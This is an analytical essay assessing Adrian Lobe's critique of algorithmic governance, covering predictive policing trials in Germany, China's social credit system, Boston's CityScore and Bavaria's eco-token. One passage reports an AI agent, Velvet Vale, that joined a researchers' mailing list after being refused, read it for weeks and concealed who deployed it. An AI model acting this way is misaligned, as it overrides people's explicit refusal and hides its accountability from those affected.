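# Adrian Lobe on algorithmic governance, scoring and predictive systems

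## Who Adrian Lobe is and how he thinks data govern people

Adrian Lobe is a German journalist who writes essays on technology and society for German-language newspapers, including the Berlin daily taz. Since 2022 he has written for taz about data brokers, iris scans, the data company Palantir and the hack of the ancestry service 23andMe. In 2019 the Munich publisher C.H. Beck released his book *Speichern und Strafen*, subtitled "Society in Data Prison". Lobe sets out his general account of how data govern people in the book's introduction, which David Burnett translated into English as *Store and Punish* (2020).

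An algorithm is a series of instructions for turning an input into a result. A score is a number that an algorithm calculates about a person or a place so that somebody can rank, reward, refuse or investigate them. An imaginary car insurer, for example, has the records of 10,000 drivers. Its software finds that drivers who braked hard more than five times in a hundred kilometres had twice as many accidents as the rest. From then on, a driver who brakes hard six times in that distance gets a worse score and pays more. Nobody at the company chose five as the limit; the software derived it from the records. Much of Lobe's argument is about rules that arise this way and what happens when they spread from car insurance to policing, welfare and the home.

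### From the census to the search engine

Lobe grants that keeping records on people is very old. In an example he borrows from the physicist Andreas Weigend, once Amazon's chief scientist, Sumerian priests some 6,000 years ago kept the clay tablets that listed property, debts and taxes, and decided who could consult them. Lobe thinks that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon now hold the priests' position, but that their archive covers individuals in great detail and that they can use it to steer whole societies.

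The theory behind this comes from Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French philosopher who studied how prisons, clinics and states exercise power. He used the word "governmentality" for a form of power that targets a population. In the eighteenth century, on his account, governments noticed that the people they ruled had measurable regularities, such as birth and death rates, life expectancy, illness and diet. A government could not direct every cart, passer-by and thief in a growing town, but it could use statistics to estimate how many of each to expect, and then organise the town so that useful traffic grew and dangerous traffic shrank.

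Lobe dates Foucault's lectures on governmentality to 1974–75, in both the German original and the translation. Foucault gave them in 1977–78, under the title *Security, Territory, Population*. The error is small, but it obscures a change in Foucault's thinking that matters to Lobe's argument. In 1975, the year of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault was writing about institutions that train individual bodies. By 1978 he had turned to techniques that act on population averages while letting people move about. Lobe draws on both periods, and most of his examples of data at work fit the later one, although the prison in his subtitle comes from the earlier.

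Lobe argues that states have now lost their lead in this kind of knowledge. Google's maps show swimming pools that owners built without a permit, and its search engine registers in real time where people are searching for baby formula or pornography. Facebook had over two billion users when he wrote, and he compares its status update prompt to a disguised survey. He writes that Apple counts the steps of more than 800 million people. He also cites a Google patent for a home system that uses a kitchen camera to estimate, over days or weeks, how many people live in the house. A "household policy manager" would track how long the children sit in front of screens and what tone the family uses at home.

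Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. A patent doesn't prove that anyone sells or uses the idea it protects. The 800 million figure is the number of active iPhone users, and Apple doesn't necessarily have the step counts stored on their phones. Lobe calls Facebook status updates representative surveys, but they aren't representative, because Facebook learns only about people who joined, and mostly what they choose to tell it. A statistics office tries to count everybody or draw a sample that stands for everybody. Still, a few companies do hold records of what people search for and where they go, which no census has ever asked for.

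Lobe goes further and calls these companies "parastatal" because they set rules of behaviour, monitor the population and collect evidence for criminal trials. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument, because knowing a lot about people is different from being able to make them do things. His example of a rule of behaviour is that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, advises users not to smoke. Users can ignore that advice, whereas a state can tax cigarettes and fine restaurants that allow smoking. Similarly, a recording from someone's living room is dangerous to them mainly because the state can use it in court to send them to jail.

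Janosik Herder's *Regieren Algorithmen?* ("Do Algorithms Govern?") offers a better version of the claim. It also starts from governmentality, and argues that algorithmic models matter politically because they do what the liberal state used to do. But its subtitle uses the phrase "gentle influence", which seems about right. Government in Foucault's later sense largely means arranging conditions so that people tend to act as one hopes, and a company that orders the search results of millions does something similar. Lobe has a case if "state-like" means shaping conduct on a large scale, but he hasn't made one if it means having the power to compel.

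Klaus Lenk, of the University of Oldenburg, distinguishes companies from the state and examines how far public authorities can and may adopt the steering tools of global companies. The distinction is useful because the same tool has a different effect when an authority uses it on people who can't switch to another provider. But there is a problem even without the comparison to a state. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Die Macht der Daten* ("The Power of Data"), treats the relation between companies and individuals as itself a relation of power, which anyone who wants to use AI ethically has to understand.

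### From counting to predicting

Lobe also describes states as customers for prediction. He quotes the nineteenth-century journalist and politician Émile de Girardin, "gouverner, c'est prévoir" (to govern is to foresee), and argues that data analysis has made foresight much more effective. British authorities search data for signs of domestic abuse, the American tax agency uses software to predict tax evasion, and police forces forecast burglaries, a practice from which Lobe derives his idea of a "post-penal society" that blocks offences in advance. He compares a state that works like this to a gambler who bets on the future behaviour of citizens. The comparison is good, but his claim that foresight has become more effective depends on how often the state's predictions are right, and he gives no hit rates in the introduction.

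Lobe takes his name for this way of governing from Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher. By "algorithmic governmentality" she means a rationality that rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of big data, with the aim of modelling, anticipating and affecting what people may do before they do it. She writes that such a power does not seek to govern reality, "but to govern on the basis of reality". One way to read this is through the example of a tax office. Officials used to have some idea of why people cheat and what an honest return looks like. An algorithmic system can flag a return without knowing either, simply because the return resembles those of past cheats.

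### Norms that nobody decreed

Foucault described a society in which church, state and psychiatry laid down from above what was normal and what was sick or perverse. Lobe, drawing on the Italian philosopher and media theorist Matteo Pasquinelli, thinks this order has been reversed. Pasquinelli argues that since the late 1970s pattern recognition has emerged as a "computational norm", a standard of behaviour that computers work out statistically from below. The five hard brakes of the imaginary insurer are a norm of this type. Lobe writes that algorithms now decide who is sick, creative or creditworthy, and that computers settle what is true or false, legal or illegal, good or evil.

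Pasquinelli is more careful than Lobe. In the passage Lobe quotes, Pasquinelli says the computational norm has replaced the old institutional norm "in some cases", which Lobe turns into a general reversal. The phrase "from below" also needs a caveat. The insurer's threshold came out of the records, but somebody at the company chose to record braking, chose to predict accidents, and chose to charge bad brakers more rather than offer them a driving course. These are management decisions at an ordinary institution. Lobe half concedes this when he complains that users can't find out who wrote the code, since he assumes that somebody did.

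Lobe's two authorities also differ on norms. Rouvroy calls the rationality she describes "(a)normative", which suggests a power that does without norms, or at least without stating any. Pasquinelli's main point is that there is a new norm. Lobe cites them within a few paragraphs of each other and doesn't remark on the difference. The two views are probably compatible, because a calculated average can pressure people much as a norm does, without anyone having to announce or defend it. That would also explain why Lobe finds it worse than the old arrangement, in which people could argue with the bishop or psychiatrist who declared what was normal.

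Lobe worries most about the calculated norm being built into machines. Schools and barracks drilled people, but the pacifist could refuse to take up arms, the teacher could resign and the pupil could rebel. In contrast, he writes, "Computer commands cannot be disobeyed." When a face-recognition system keeps a door shut, the person outside can't learn why and has no office to appeal to, which Lobe compares to Kafka's *The Trial*. This is what he means when he says that wherever there is code, there is a form of power.

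Later in the book he applies the point to law, in a chapter subtitled "Who still needs laws when there are program codes?". Dagmar Boedicker (2020), in *Adrian Lobe*, a review for the journal of a German association of computer professionals, quotes him as saying that algorithmic decisions suspend legal norms and generate norms of their own. She also presents the strongest argument in this part of the book, which is that norms in a democracy come from negotiation, and a technical default that makes a breach impossible takes the norm out of politics. It also removes a source of information, because frequent rule-breaking reveals social problems. If half the tenants in a town sublet against the rules, the council learns something about rents that it would not learn if software blocked every such listing.

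People still get round software by leaving their phones at home, entering false answers, or finding an employee who can override the system. Code is also easier to change than a barracks. The hard part is getting the company or ministry that owns it to change it, which is a matter of law and organisation, as it was before computers. Lobe's contrast between software and the old institutions holds best where no human intervenes between the result and the person it affects.

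### The data prison

Lobe also adds an image of his own, the data prison (*Datengefängnis*). The German title of his book plays on *Überwachen und Strafen*, the German title of Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, replacing "watch" with "store". In that book Foucault analysed the panopticon, a ring-shaped prison where a guard in a central tower can see into every cell. The prisoners never know whether he is looking, so they behave as though he always is, even when the tower is empty.

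Lobe thinks data storage now does the job of the prison guard. He writes "Jedes Speichern ist Arrest" (every act of storing data is an arrest). In his view, a face-recognition camera detains a passer-by for an instant, takes their particulars and puts their data into investigative custody. He calls these events "micro-arrests" and thinks people put up with them only because nobody touches their bodies. With enough cameras, he argues, they add up to a prison without walls or guards, whose inmates resemble prisoners on day release. He likens the smartphone to an electronic shackle, the smart home to house arrest, and Alexa, Siri and Cortana to warders. He also thinks the inmates build this prison themselves, and in a passage Boedicker quotes, he explains how this came about. He argues that the counterculture of 1968 dismantled the old disciplinary institutions and that obedience, which people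 increasingly understood as self-discipline, took a new form.

One objection is that people buy phones because they like them and can switch them off, while prisoners have no such option. Lobe could reply that the choice is less free than it looks once employers and banks expect people to have a phone, and that hardly anyone who accepts a fitness tracker agrees to every later use of the data. These replies have some force, but they show only that consent is weak, not that anybody is locked up. Andy Hedgecock, in *The downside of data*, finds a similar theme in the sociologist Steffen Mau's *The Metric Society*, where people collude in their own subjugation by monitoring themselves. Hedgecock distinguishes this from stories of persecution by clearly identified oppressors, such as *The Trial*. Lobe wants to combine the two ideas, describing people both as prisoners arrested by strangers and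 as customers who willingly queue for handcuffs.

A second difficulty is that the comparison with the panopticon only partly fits. Foucault's prisoner behaves because he believes that someone may be watching. Lobe writes that people "willingly imprison themselves", but also that they report their movements unwittingly and don't find the searches intrusive. People who don't notice that they are being watched have no reason to behave differently because of it. So much of the data prison lacks the mechanism that made the panopticon work, and any harm the stored data do there must come from what somebody later decides on the basis of them.

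Lobe's less famous image of an electronic criminal record fits this better. He says that the constant logging of searches, journeys and locations amounts to such a record for everyone, including people whom no court has ever convicted. A record of that kind can sit unread for ten years and then lead to someone losing a job or a visa, though it confines nobody. How much harm it does depends on who may read it and what they may do with it, which one can find out case by case.

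Reviewers mostly liked the book. Boedicker found it both unsettling and entertaining. Her one reservation was that regular readers of her journal would already know some of the facts, but she valued the philosophical and democratic framework that Lobe puts around them. Marcel Arand (2025), in *Leben in der Datengesellschaft* ("Life in the Data Society"), a review for a student magazine in Hamburg, is more favourable and calls the book a wake-up call. Arand praises its sober, factual tone, but that description doesn't fit well with the book's portrayal of Siri as a prison warder. He also credits Lobe with proposing solutions but doesn't name any. He quotes one of Lobe's more concrete worries, about what happens at a border to people whom biometric systems can't read, such as someone who has lost their fingers in an accident at work or whose eyes no iris scanner can register. Neither reviewer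 tests the prison image or the claim about state-like companies.

### From calculated humans to negotiating machines

In his later essays for taz, Lobe applies the theme to newer technology. "Der berechnete Mensch" ("The Calculated Human"), of 26 February 2023, is about AI systems that influence people's decisions, from algorithms and ready-made phrases to smart refrigerators, and how much autonomy remains. "Influence" is a milder word than "arrest" and closer to Herder's wording.

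On 2 March 2026 Lobe discussed Moltbook, which the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched in late January. DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) describes it as a Reddit-style site where thousands of AI assistants talk to one another. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are soon to shop and plan trips for people, and Lobe raises the possibility that new social norms will emerge from dealings between bots. Such norms would go beyond Pasquinelli's computational norm, which summarises what people have done, because they would arise from what programs do with each other.

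Moltbook is weak evidence for it. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) describes bots that advertised cryptocurrency and founded religions, and calls the site digital theatre. According to *The Moltbook and OpenClaw FAQ*, experts report that humans control many of the bots and that observers overestimate the bots' autonomy. The FAQ describes the site as a playground for now, though it says an exchange of good practice between agents might make sense one day.

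Matthias Kettemann's *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* ("An AI Agent Knocks at the Door") describes an agent named Velvet Vale that tried to join the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, which has about 7,500 subscribers. In early September the association told the agent that it was not welcome. The agent subscribed anyway, through the list's automatic sign-up, and read along for weeks before it introduced itself on 15 October. For those weeks the sign-up software overrode the association's refusal, much as Lobe would expect. Once people noticed, the association removed the agent within hours. Researchers sent more than a hundred replies within two days. Kettemann's complaint is about responsibility, because the agent never disclosed who had set its task, presumably a private individual.

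## Police forecasts and the punishment of acts not yet committed

Police forecasts are Lobe's main example of a state acting on predictions of what its citizens will do. Predictive policing uses data on past crimes to estimate where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Lobe objects that it casts suspicion on people who have done nothing, replaces punishment with prevention, and makes the state more anxious the more the state relies on it. The strength of these objections depends a good deal on which kind of forecast he means.

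### How a burglary forecast works

The best-known German program is Precobs, short for Pre Crime Observation System, which a private company developed in 2011 to forecast home burglaries. According to Egbert and Krasmann's *Predictive Policing* (2019), a study that draws on 45 interviews and nine field observations, Precobs relies on the near-repeat theory, which says that after one burglary the risk of another nearby rises for a short time. The same burglars may return to streets they know, or the area may attract different burglars, perhaps because its houses have poor locks. Police can send a patrol without knowing which explanation is right. Supporters of the software usually give the first, although police solve so few burglaries that there is little evidence for it. Several studies have confirmed the near-repeat pattern, but research by Hamburg's police suggests that it doesn't appear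 everywhere.

Before Precobs goes live, its makers search several years of burglary records for areas where near repeats were common. Police then enter each new burglary, with its place, time, loot and method of entry. The program checks for signs of a professional, on the assumption that only professionals return. Bulky or worthless loot counts against this, and so does a smashed window, because breaking it makes noise. If the burglary passes the filter and lies in one of the near-repeat areas, the program raises an alarm, which an officer accepts or rejects. In Baden-Württemberg, police responded to an accepted alarm by sending extra patrols to a circle of 500 metres around the burgled home for seven days.

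Other states wrote their own versions. Berlin's program, KrimPro, filters burglaries by scoring each burglary rather than a person. Drilling adds 300 points, stolen bank cards add 150, and stolen clothes or food subtract 50. SKALA, in North Rhine-Westphalia, adds data that the police bought from a marketing firm about residents, buildings and purchasing power in districts of about 400 households. Couples with two incomes and no children are relevant because their homes stand empty during the day.

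Statewatch's *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit* ("New Technology, Old Injustice") distinguishes such place-based forecasts from person-based ones, which estimate the chance that a particular person or group will commit a crime or become a victim of one. In 2013 the Chicago police began a list of people at risk of shooting someone or being shot, with scores from 0 to 500. A person's score rose if friends or relatives had been involved in shootings. fluter's *Jetzt wird's kriminell* ("Now It Gets Criminal"), an article in a German magazine for young people, gives the number of people on the list as around 400,000.

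Germany also has a person-based system, RADAR-iTE, for assessing people whom the police already regard as potential Islamist attackers. Officers fill in a questionnaire on 73 features, such as past violence or experience with explosives. A spreadsheet then sorts the person into one of three risk levels, which helps the police decide whom to watch first.

### Suspicion without a suspect

Lobe writes that digitalisation has introduced a new offence, "the precrime". He says a person can come under suspicion just by thinking of a crime or producing data "typical of a criminal". He also sees everyone's stored data as an electronic criminal record, which he thinks conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

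Lobe's example, however, is a patrol car on its way to a neighbourhood with a high risk of burglary. Precobs does not identify individuals, so a false alarm means little more for residents than seeing a police car, whereas in welfare-fraud detection it affects a particular person. *Vor die Lage kommen* ("Getting Ahead of the Situation"), a policy brief by the think tank interface from the early years of the German programs, concludes that predictive policing as Germany then practised it did not encroach on civil rights. The civil-rights activist Katharina Nocun, in fluter, also sees purely place-based forecasts as fairly unproblematic.

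This is slightly too generous, because officers who patrol a flagged area also deal with the people they find there. Egbert and Krasmann describe officers checking cars with out-of-town number plates in and around such an area. A driver the officers stop is under suspicion because of a forecast and a number plate. Baden-Württemberg also loaded data on unemployment and the share of migrants into Precobs. The automatic alarms came from police records, but the officers who decided on them could also see the other data.

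Even so, the presumption of innocence mainly forbids the state to treat someone as guilty before a court has convicted them, and neither a patrol nor an identity check does that. Lobe would have had a much better case with Chicago's list, which scored individuals. Someone with no intention of hurting anybody could get a high score and a police visit partly because of whom they knew, and the list rated likely victims and likely gunmen on the same scale. Lobe's phrase about data "typical of a criminal" fits this kind of system well, but it is a poor description of a burglary map. *Self-imposed Algorithmic Thoughtlessness and the Automation of Crime Control* (2022), a legal study of person-based forecasting, concludes that the technology undermines constitutional guarantees.

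### Prevention in place of punishment

In Lobe's "post-penal society", technology induces people to obey the law, so there is nothing left to punish. The sanction is that people can't commit the act at all. He calls this "punishing without actual punishment" and thinks it would freeze social relations as they are.

A car that won't start when its driver is drunk fits this description, but a police patrol doesn't, because it only makes burglary riskier, and most of that risk is the prospect of prison. The Chicago police also relied on punishment and added their forecasts to it. They told people about their high scores and threatened them with the full severity of the law if they didn't change.

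Egbert and Krasmann also doubt that current systems are as new as comparisons with science fiction suggest. They found that the German programs mostly project past patterns a few days ahead, as police analysts with maps had long done. But they expect forecasts about individuals and their social networks to make police work more pre-emptive. Lobe may therefore be describing a later stage, but burglary software is poor evidence that police have reached it.

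It is also unclear how bad it would be to prevent burglaries this way, since nobody has a right to commit them. Boedicker's objection, that such technology takes norms out of politics, applies much more strongly to protest. Lobe includes "the next protest marches" among the things the state bets on, and a forecast that helped police stop a march before it formed would do far more damage than one that helped them prevent a burglary.

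### The patrol that finds nothing

Lobe's third argument is more interesting, and it is testable. When a patrol drives through a high-risk area and meets no burglar, the officers can't tell whether their presence scared one off or the forecast was wrong. Lobe thinks this insecurity turns the state into "a highly neurotic machine" that becomes more preventive and restrictive and collects more data, in which it finds more risks.

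He is right about any single night, but a police force can learn more from many nights. Suppose software flags 100 areas, and the police patrol 50 of them, chosen by lot, and leave the other 50 alone. If two burglaries occur in the patrolled areas and five in the others, the patrols probably deter burglars. If two occur in each group, there is no sign that the patrols do. The unpatrolled areas also test the forecast, because no patrol can have deterred burglars there. If they have no more burglaries than 50 ordinary areas, there is no sign that the software can identify dangerous places.

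With so few burglaries, the difference could be due to chance. If patrols had no effect and seven burglaries fell on the two groups at random, the patrolled group would still get two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time. With ten times as many areas, and 20 burglaries against 50, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Lobe treats the uncertainty as inherent in prevention, but much of it depends on how many areas the police are willing to leave unpatrolled, and for how long.

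Officials often judge forecasting software without a comparison. After a test in Munich and Middle Franconia, Bavaria's interior minister said he assumed that Precobs had made an important contribution to a "positive development", and announced that the state would buy it or similar software for permanent use, according to the Bavarian government. An operator of Precobs in Baden-Württemberg reasoned similarly in an interview for Gerstner and Dohse's *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (2023), saying that if there are hardly any follow-up burglaries, the software must be having some effect. Lobe's argument should make people wary of this mistake. Recorded home burglaries in Germany fell from 167,136 in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017, in states with and without forecasting software.

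### What the German trials found

Baden-Württemberg first tried Precobs in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe from October 2015 to April 2016, with a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg as outside evaluator. The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group. Near repeats became rarer in the areas the software covered, but the evaluators couldn't tell whether the patrols were the reason. *Big Data bei der Polizei* (2017), a press release from the state's data protection commissioner (LfDI), summed up the results as hardly any positive effects. That is harsher than the evaluation, which found hints of a moderate effect.

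A second trial began in August 2017, this time with an experiment. According to Gerstner and Dohse, nobody in Germany had evaluated a police measure with a true experiment before. Once an officer had accepted an alarm, a web application randomly sent it to the patrols or withheld it. Where it was withheld, local police carried on as usual. The researchers then counted further burglaries within 500 metres and seven days. Officers also raised alarms by hand, called "operator alarms", for burglaries just outside the near-repeat areas.

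| | Alarms sent to patrols | Alarms withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 95 | 76 |
| No follow-up burglary | 74.7% | 78.9% |
| Follow-up burglaries in total | 34 | 30 |
| Follow-up burglaries per alarm | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| No follow-up, automatic alarms only | 82% of 22 | 67% of 18 |
| No follow-up, operator alarms only | 73% of 63 | 84% of 56 |

In these raw figures, the alarms made almost no difference overall. The automatic alarms appeared to reduce burglaries and the operator alarms to increase them, but neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers found an effect across all alarms only after adjusting for other factors, above all the distance to the nearest motorway or federal road. They then estimated 0.29 fewer burglaries for each alarm sent. That figure deserves limited weight because random assignment is meant to make such adjustments unnecessary, the researchers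 tried several models, and they themselves say the mechanism is hard to grasp.

The experiment also differed from the invented one above because police increased their presence after a burglary even without an alarm. In Stuttgart, the time they spent in the area rose by about 180% after an alarm they received and by about 85% after one they didn't. In Karlsruhe the figures were 31% and 23%, so the two groups there got nearly the same treatment. This similarity could hide a real benefit of patrolling. On the other hand, a burglar who moved to the next town would count as a success. Stuttgart's police spent about 79 hours on each alarm. If each alarm prevented 0.29 burglaries, they spent about 270 hours per burglary prevented, though they would have spent part of that time there anyway.

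North Rhine-Westphalia has better evidence on whether forecasts pick the right places. Polizei NRW's *Abschlussbericht SKALA* (2018), the project's final report, says that burglary was often three to four times as likely in selected forecast areas as in other residential districts of the same police area. This doesn't show whether patrols prevented any burglaries. The state tried to test that by assigning areas at random, but Gerstner and Dohse note that there were too few cases for a useful result.

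Lobe's theory implies that uncertainty like this should drive the police towards more forecasting, but the record is mixed. Baden-Württemberg stopped using Precobs when the licence ran out after the first trial, partly because the results were unclear. It used the program again for the second trial, then dropped it in 2019. Lower Saxony tested an IBM system in 2015, rejected it because nobody could show a sufficient effect, and went on to write its own. Bavaria planned to extend its forecasts from burglary to assault, pickpocketing and other street crime. Egbert and Krasmann explain the expansion without appealing to neurosis. Police forces had already put a lot of time and money into the technology, and large organisations tend to continue what they have started.

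### From burglary maps to data platforms

Egbert and Krasmann also expected police software to move from single forecasts towards platforms that link many databases, including some from outside the police. Hesse had started doing this in 2017 with hessenDATA, which is built on software from Palantir, a company Lobe has since written about for taz. The Hessian police use it against terrorism and organised crime, and officers can search for a person and see connections between records once held in separate systems. Such a platform need not predict anything. It is much closer to Lobe's electronic criminal record than Precobs is, because it deals with named people and can bring up someone who was only a witness.

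On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional because they let the police analyse data to prevent crimes without setting a high enough threshold. The court reasoned that merging stored data is a separate intrusion from collecting it, since merging can produce new knowledge about a person. It did not forbid the platforms, but it required a sufficiently concrete danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty, for far-reaching analysis. A legislature may set a lower threshold if it strictly limits the data and the methods. Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to change its law and kept its platform.

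The ruling counts against Lobe's picture of a programmed society where people have nowhere to appeal, since the complainants won. But it did little to slow the spread of the software. By the end of 2025, police in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia were also using Palantir products, and Baden-Württemberg's parliament had passed a law that would let its police use them too.

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others, classed as high-risk. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble justifies this ban by the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on what they actually do, a position close to Lobe's first argument.

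The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to the crime. Precobs falls outside the ban because it assesses places. RADAR-iTE probably does too, since officers answer its questions about people they already suspect, and many of the answers concern past conduct. The ban is more likely to cover a list like Chicago's. A platform that only gathers what the police already know about a person makes no prediction, so limits on it have to come from police law and rulings like the one in 2023.

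## Social scoring in China, Boston and Bavaria

Governments can also steer people by giving and taking away points. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits, with consequences in unrelated areas of life. For example, a city might keep someone off a train because they broke a rule at home. Lobe has written about government by points in China, Boston and Bavaria. His warning fits parts of the Chinese system, but Boston's index grades the city government, and Bavaria never launched its scheme.

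### China's missing citizen score

In 2019 Lobe warned that the Chinese regime would introduce a system in 2020 that grades its citizens. *Social control 4.0*, an article in the German political monthly Blätter, likewise describes the Communist Party's ambition to give every Chinese citizen a behavioural score, with systems in place nationwide by 2020.

China never gave each citizen a single national score. Noesselt (2022) studied Chinese policy documents in *Chinas Sozialkreditsysteme* and found many state and private scoring models that share a name, but no uniform system run from the top.

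The 2020 date comes from a plan that China's State Council, its cabinet, published in June 2014. Noesselt explains that the idea began in the 1990s as a way to judge whether bank customers would repay loans. Politicians later added a moral side, after public anger about corrupt officials and people who put profit before decency. The 2014 plan also mentions food scandals and poor safety checks on medicines. It uses one word, "credit", for a borrower's reliability, a drug company's safety record and a citizen's honesty, which probably encouraged foreign readers to think it described a single grade.

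The harshest part of the existing system is a court blacklist of people and companies that ignore valid rulings. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, those on the list face limits on luxury travel, premium services and expensive purchases until they pay what they owe. The penalty reaches into unrelated areas of life, as Lobe feared. But it is based on a specific act on which a court has ruled, not on an algorithm's assessment of someone's character. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal* from the system's early years, also found that blacklisting had so far affected only people who had broken specific laws or failed to meet legal obligations. This is reassuring only to the extent that the courts are fair. A critic of the government who loses a defamation case and doesn't pay could be blacklisted too.

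In Noesselt's reading, the national government was mainly building a credit system for companies between 2014 and 2021. A national platform collects information on firms, anyone can look up the ratings online, and a bad rating hurts a firm's chances of winning public contracts.

Local pilots came closer to Lobe's description. More than 30 local governments tried their own schemes, and the best known, in Rongcheng, was social scoring in the full sense. Participants started with 1,000 points, gained more by volunteering and lost some by breaking rules. High scorers got perks at libraries and swimming pools, while a very low score could, in extreme cases, affect promotions, school places and the right to buy train or plane tickets. Each local authority decided which behaviour was bad, so people could lose points in one town for something that carried no penalty in another.

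Private companies also scored people. Sesame Credit, from the payments company Ant Financial, rates users of its Alipay app on their payment record and on what they buy and do online. Observers expected the central government to choose one of the private models as the national blueprint, but it never did. *The Global Age of Algorithm* warns against confusing Sesame Credit with the government pilots, a mistake that makes the Chinese system look much more unified than it was.

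The rules of 2025 and 2026 do make the system more unified, but they deal with records and lists. In March 2025 the party and the State Council issued a guideline with 23 measures, including common credit rules for the whole country. In November the main planning agency issued rules on "credit repair", in force since 1 April 2026. The law firm CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains that companies can apply under these rules to have negative entries removed. Caixin Global's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025) describes a one-time offer by the central bank to delete records of late payment on personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan if the borrower repaid in full by the end of March 2026.

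In April 2026 the State Council announced a framework for evaluating companies, which Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents partly as a way to help small firms get loans. New rules on managing lists of serious violators took effect on 15 July, as 卢 (2026) reported in *事关严重违法失信名单管理 这一新规今起施行*. The government published a draft of a general social credit law in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as not enacted in January 2026.

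The Chinese region of Xinjiang offers a much stronger example for Lobe's argument. *The Global Age of Algorithm* describes how the authorities there combined data from checkpoints, iris scans, phones, cameras and medical check-ups, mainly to watch the Uyghur minority. Algorithms then rated residents as safe, unsafe or somewhere in between, and the authorities often sent those they considered a threat to re-education centres. This surveillance was legally separate from the social credit system, and its consequences were far worse than losing points for breaking a local rule.

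### Boston's batting average

Around the start of 2016, under Mayor Martin Walsh, Boston introduced CityScore, which grades the city's services, not its residents. Route Fifty's *Boston’s CityScore tracks runs, hits and errors in service delivery* (2016) explains that the city scores each service by comparing its current performance with a target or its historical average. For example, City of Boston's *CityScore Metric Definitions* (2019) sets a target of answering 95% of calls to the non-emergency line within 30 seconds. If staff answer only 76% in that time, and the city divides the result by the target, the score is 0.8.

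The city then combines these scores into one number. In Lobe's account, 1 is normal, 1.25 is perfect and anything below 1 is a cause for alarm. He compares the index to a stock exchange and argues that it encourages officials to think only in numbers. He also sees a "value relativism" in the index, because it turns security and equality into mathematical figures like any other.

Suppose a city has just three measures, and library use scores 1.3, pothole repair 1.2 and ambulance response 0.6. The average is 1.03, so the city looks normal even though its ambulances arrive far too late. Adding more measures makes such a failure harder to see. CityScore had 22, according to the City of Boston's budget document *Data Analytics*. If ambulances scored 0.6, the other 21 measures would need to average only 1.02 to bring the overall score to 1.00.

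How much this matters depends on the weights. City of Boston's *CityScore*, on the city's data portal, labels the overall figure "Daily average CityScore", which suggests that every measure counts equally, although an average can also be weighted. If the invented city counted ambulances twice, its score would fall to 0.93 and set off the alarm, but somebody would have to decide that ambulances matter exactly twice as much as libraries. Equal weights also reflect such a decision, and a rather odd one. Lobe's complaint about values turning into figures is strongest here.

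If the city divides results by targets, it also distorts the total. The telephone line can never score above 1.05, because nobody can answer more than 100% of calls, but library visits can double. A popular library could raise the total much more than a perfect telephone service.

But the mayor had more information than the average. The Massachusetts Municipal Association reported a plan to show Walsh the five best and five worst categories, with a breakdown of the score. The ambulances in the example would top the list of worst categories. In Boston Magazine's *What Ever Happened to CityScore?*, an official describes Walsh calling department heads to congratulate them on good numbers. The city also says that the index improved how departments work and informed the budget. Officials did use the numbers, but there is little sign that they thought *only* in numbers, as Lobe puts it.

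Lobe has a better case against the choice of measures. CityScore began with things that change quickly, such as streetlight repairs, and left school test scores and overall road conditions for later monthly or quarterly scores. A mayor who checks the index every morning will hear about streetlights far more often than about schools. Citywide figures can also hide inequality. If ambulances take four minutes to reach one half of a city and eight to reach the other, the average is six, and the service would meet a six-minute target.

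Doubts about the single number were common at the time. Bond Case Briefs' *Moneyball Invades Boston's City Hall Where Everything Is Graded* (2016) reports both praise for the city's boldness and puzzlement over whether one figure could adequately represent so many duties. Boston is an odd example of data governing people, because residents could check the score every day and learn something about their officials. Lobe also discusses it just before he turns to the computational norm, the standard calculated from below, although officials chose many of CityScore's targets themselves.

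Lobe returned to cities in a taz essay of 6 October 2022, "Die Stadt ist kein Computer" ("The City Is Not a Computer"). According to its summary, the smart city excites technology companies and the industry is growing, but a fully automated city is not such a smart idea. In his book, Lobe had called society itself a "megacomputer" with individuals as its microprocessors. The two statements are consistent if the book describes what he thinks is happening and the essay's headline describes what cities should resist. Boston is still some way from full automation, since CityScore relied on the mayor to make phone calls.

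### Bavaria's reward for taking the bus

The Bavarian government planned the "Ökotoken" (eco-token) as part of a package of climate measures. People would earn digital tokens for environmentally friendly behaviour, such as taking public transport, and exchange them for rewards such as a theatre visit or a swim. In the parliamentary question *Bayerischer Nachhaltigkeitstoken „Ökotoken“*, Karl (2021) asked whether anyone was using it yet. The state's digital ministry replied that nobody was, and that it had suspended the project mainly because of the pandemic, which made outings unsuitable as rewards.

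On 23 August 2022 taz published Lobe's essay on the plan under the headline "Guter Bürger, schlechter Bürger" ("Good Citizen, Bad Citizen"). The summary describes a digital reward system meant to encourage green behaviour. It attributes the comparison with Chinese surveillance to critics, though the headline also suggests it.

In *Soll im Freistaat Bayern ein Sozialkredit-System nach chinesischem Vorbild eingeführt werden?*, Klingen (2022) had already asked the government that May whether it was introducing a Chinese-style system. The ministry replied that it planned no social scoring on a Chinese or any other model. It said that a possible sustainability app would be voluntary, with no sanctions for using or ignoring it.

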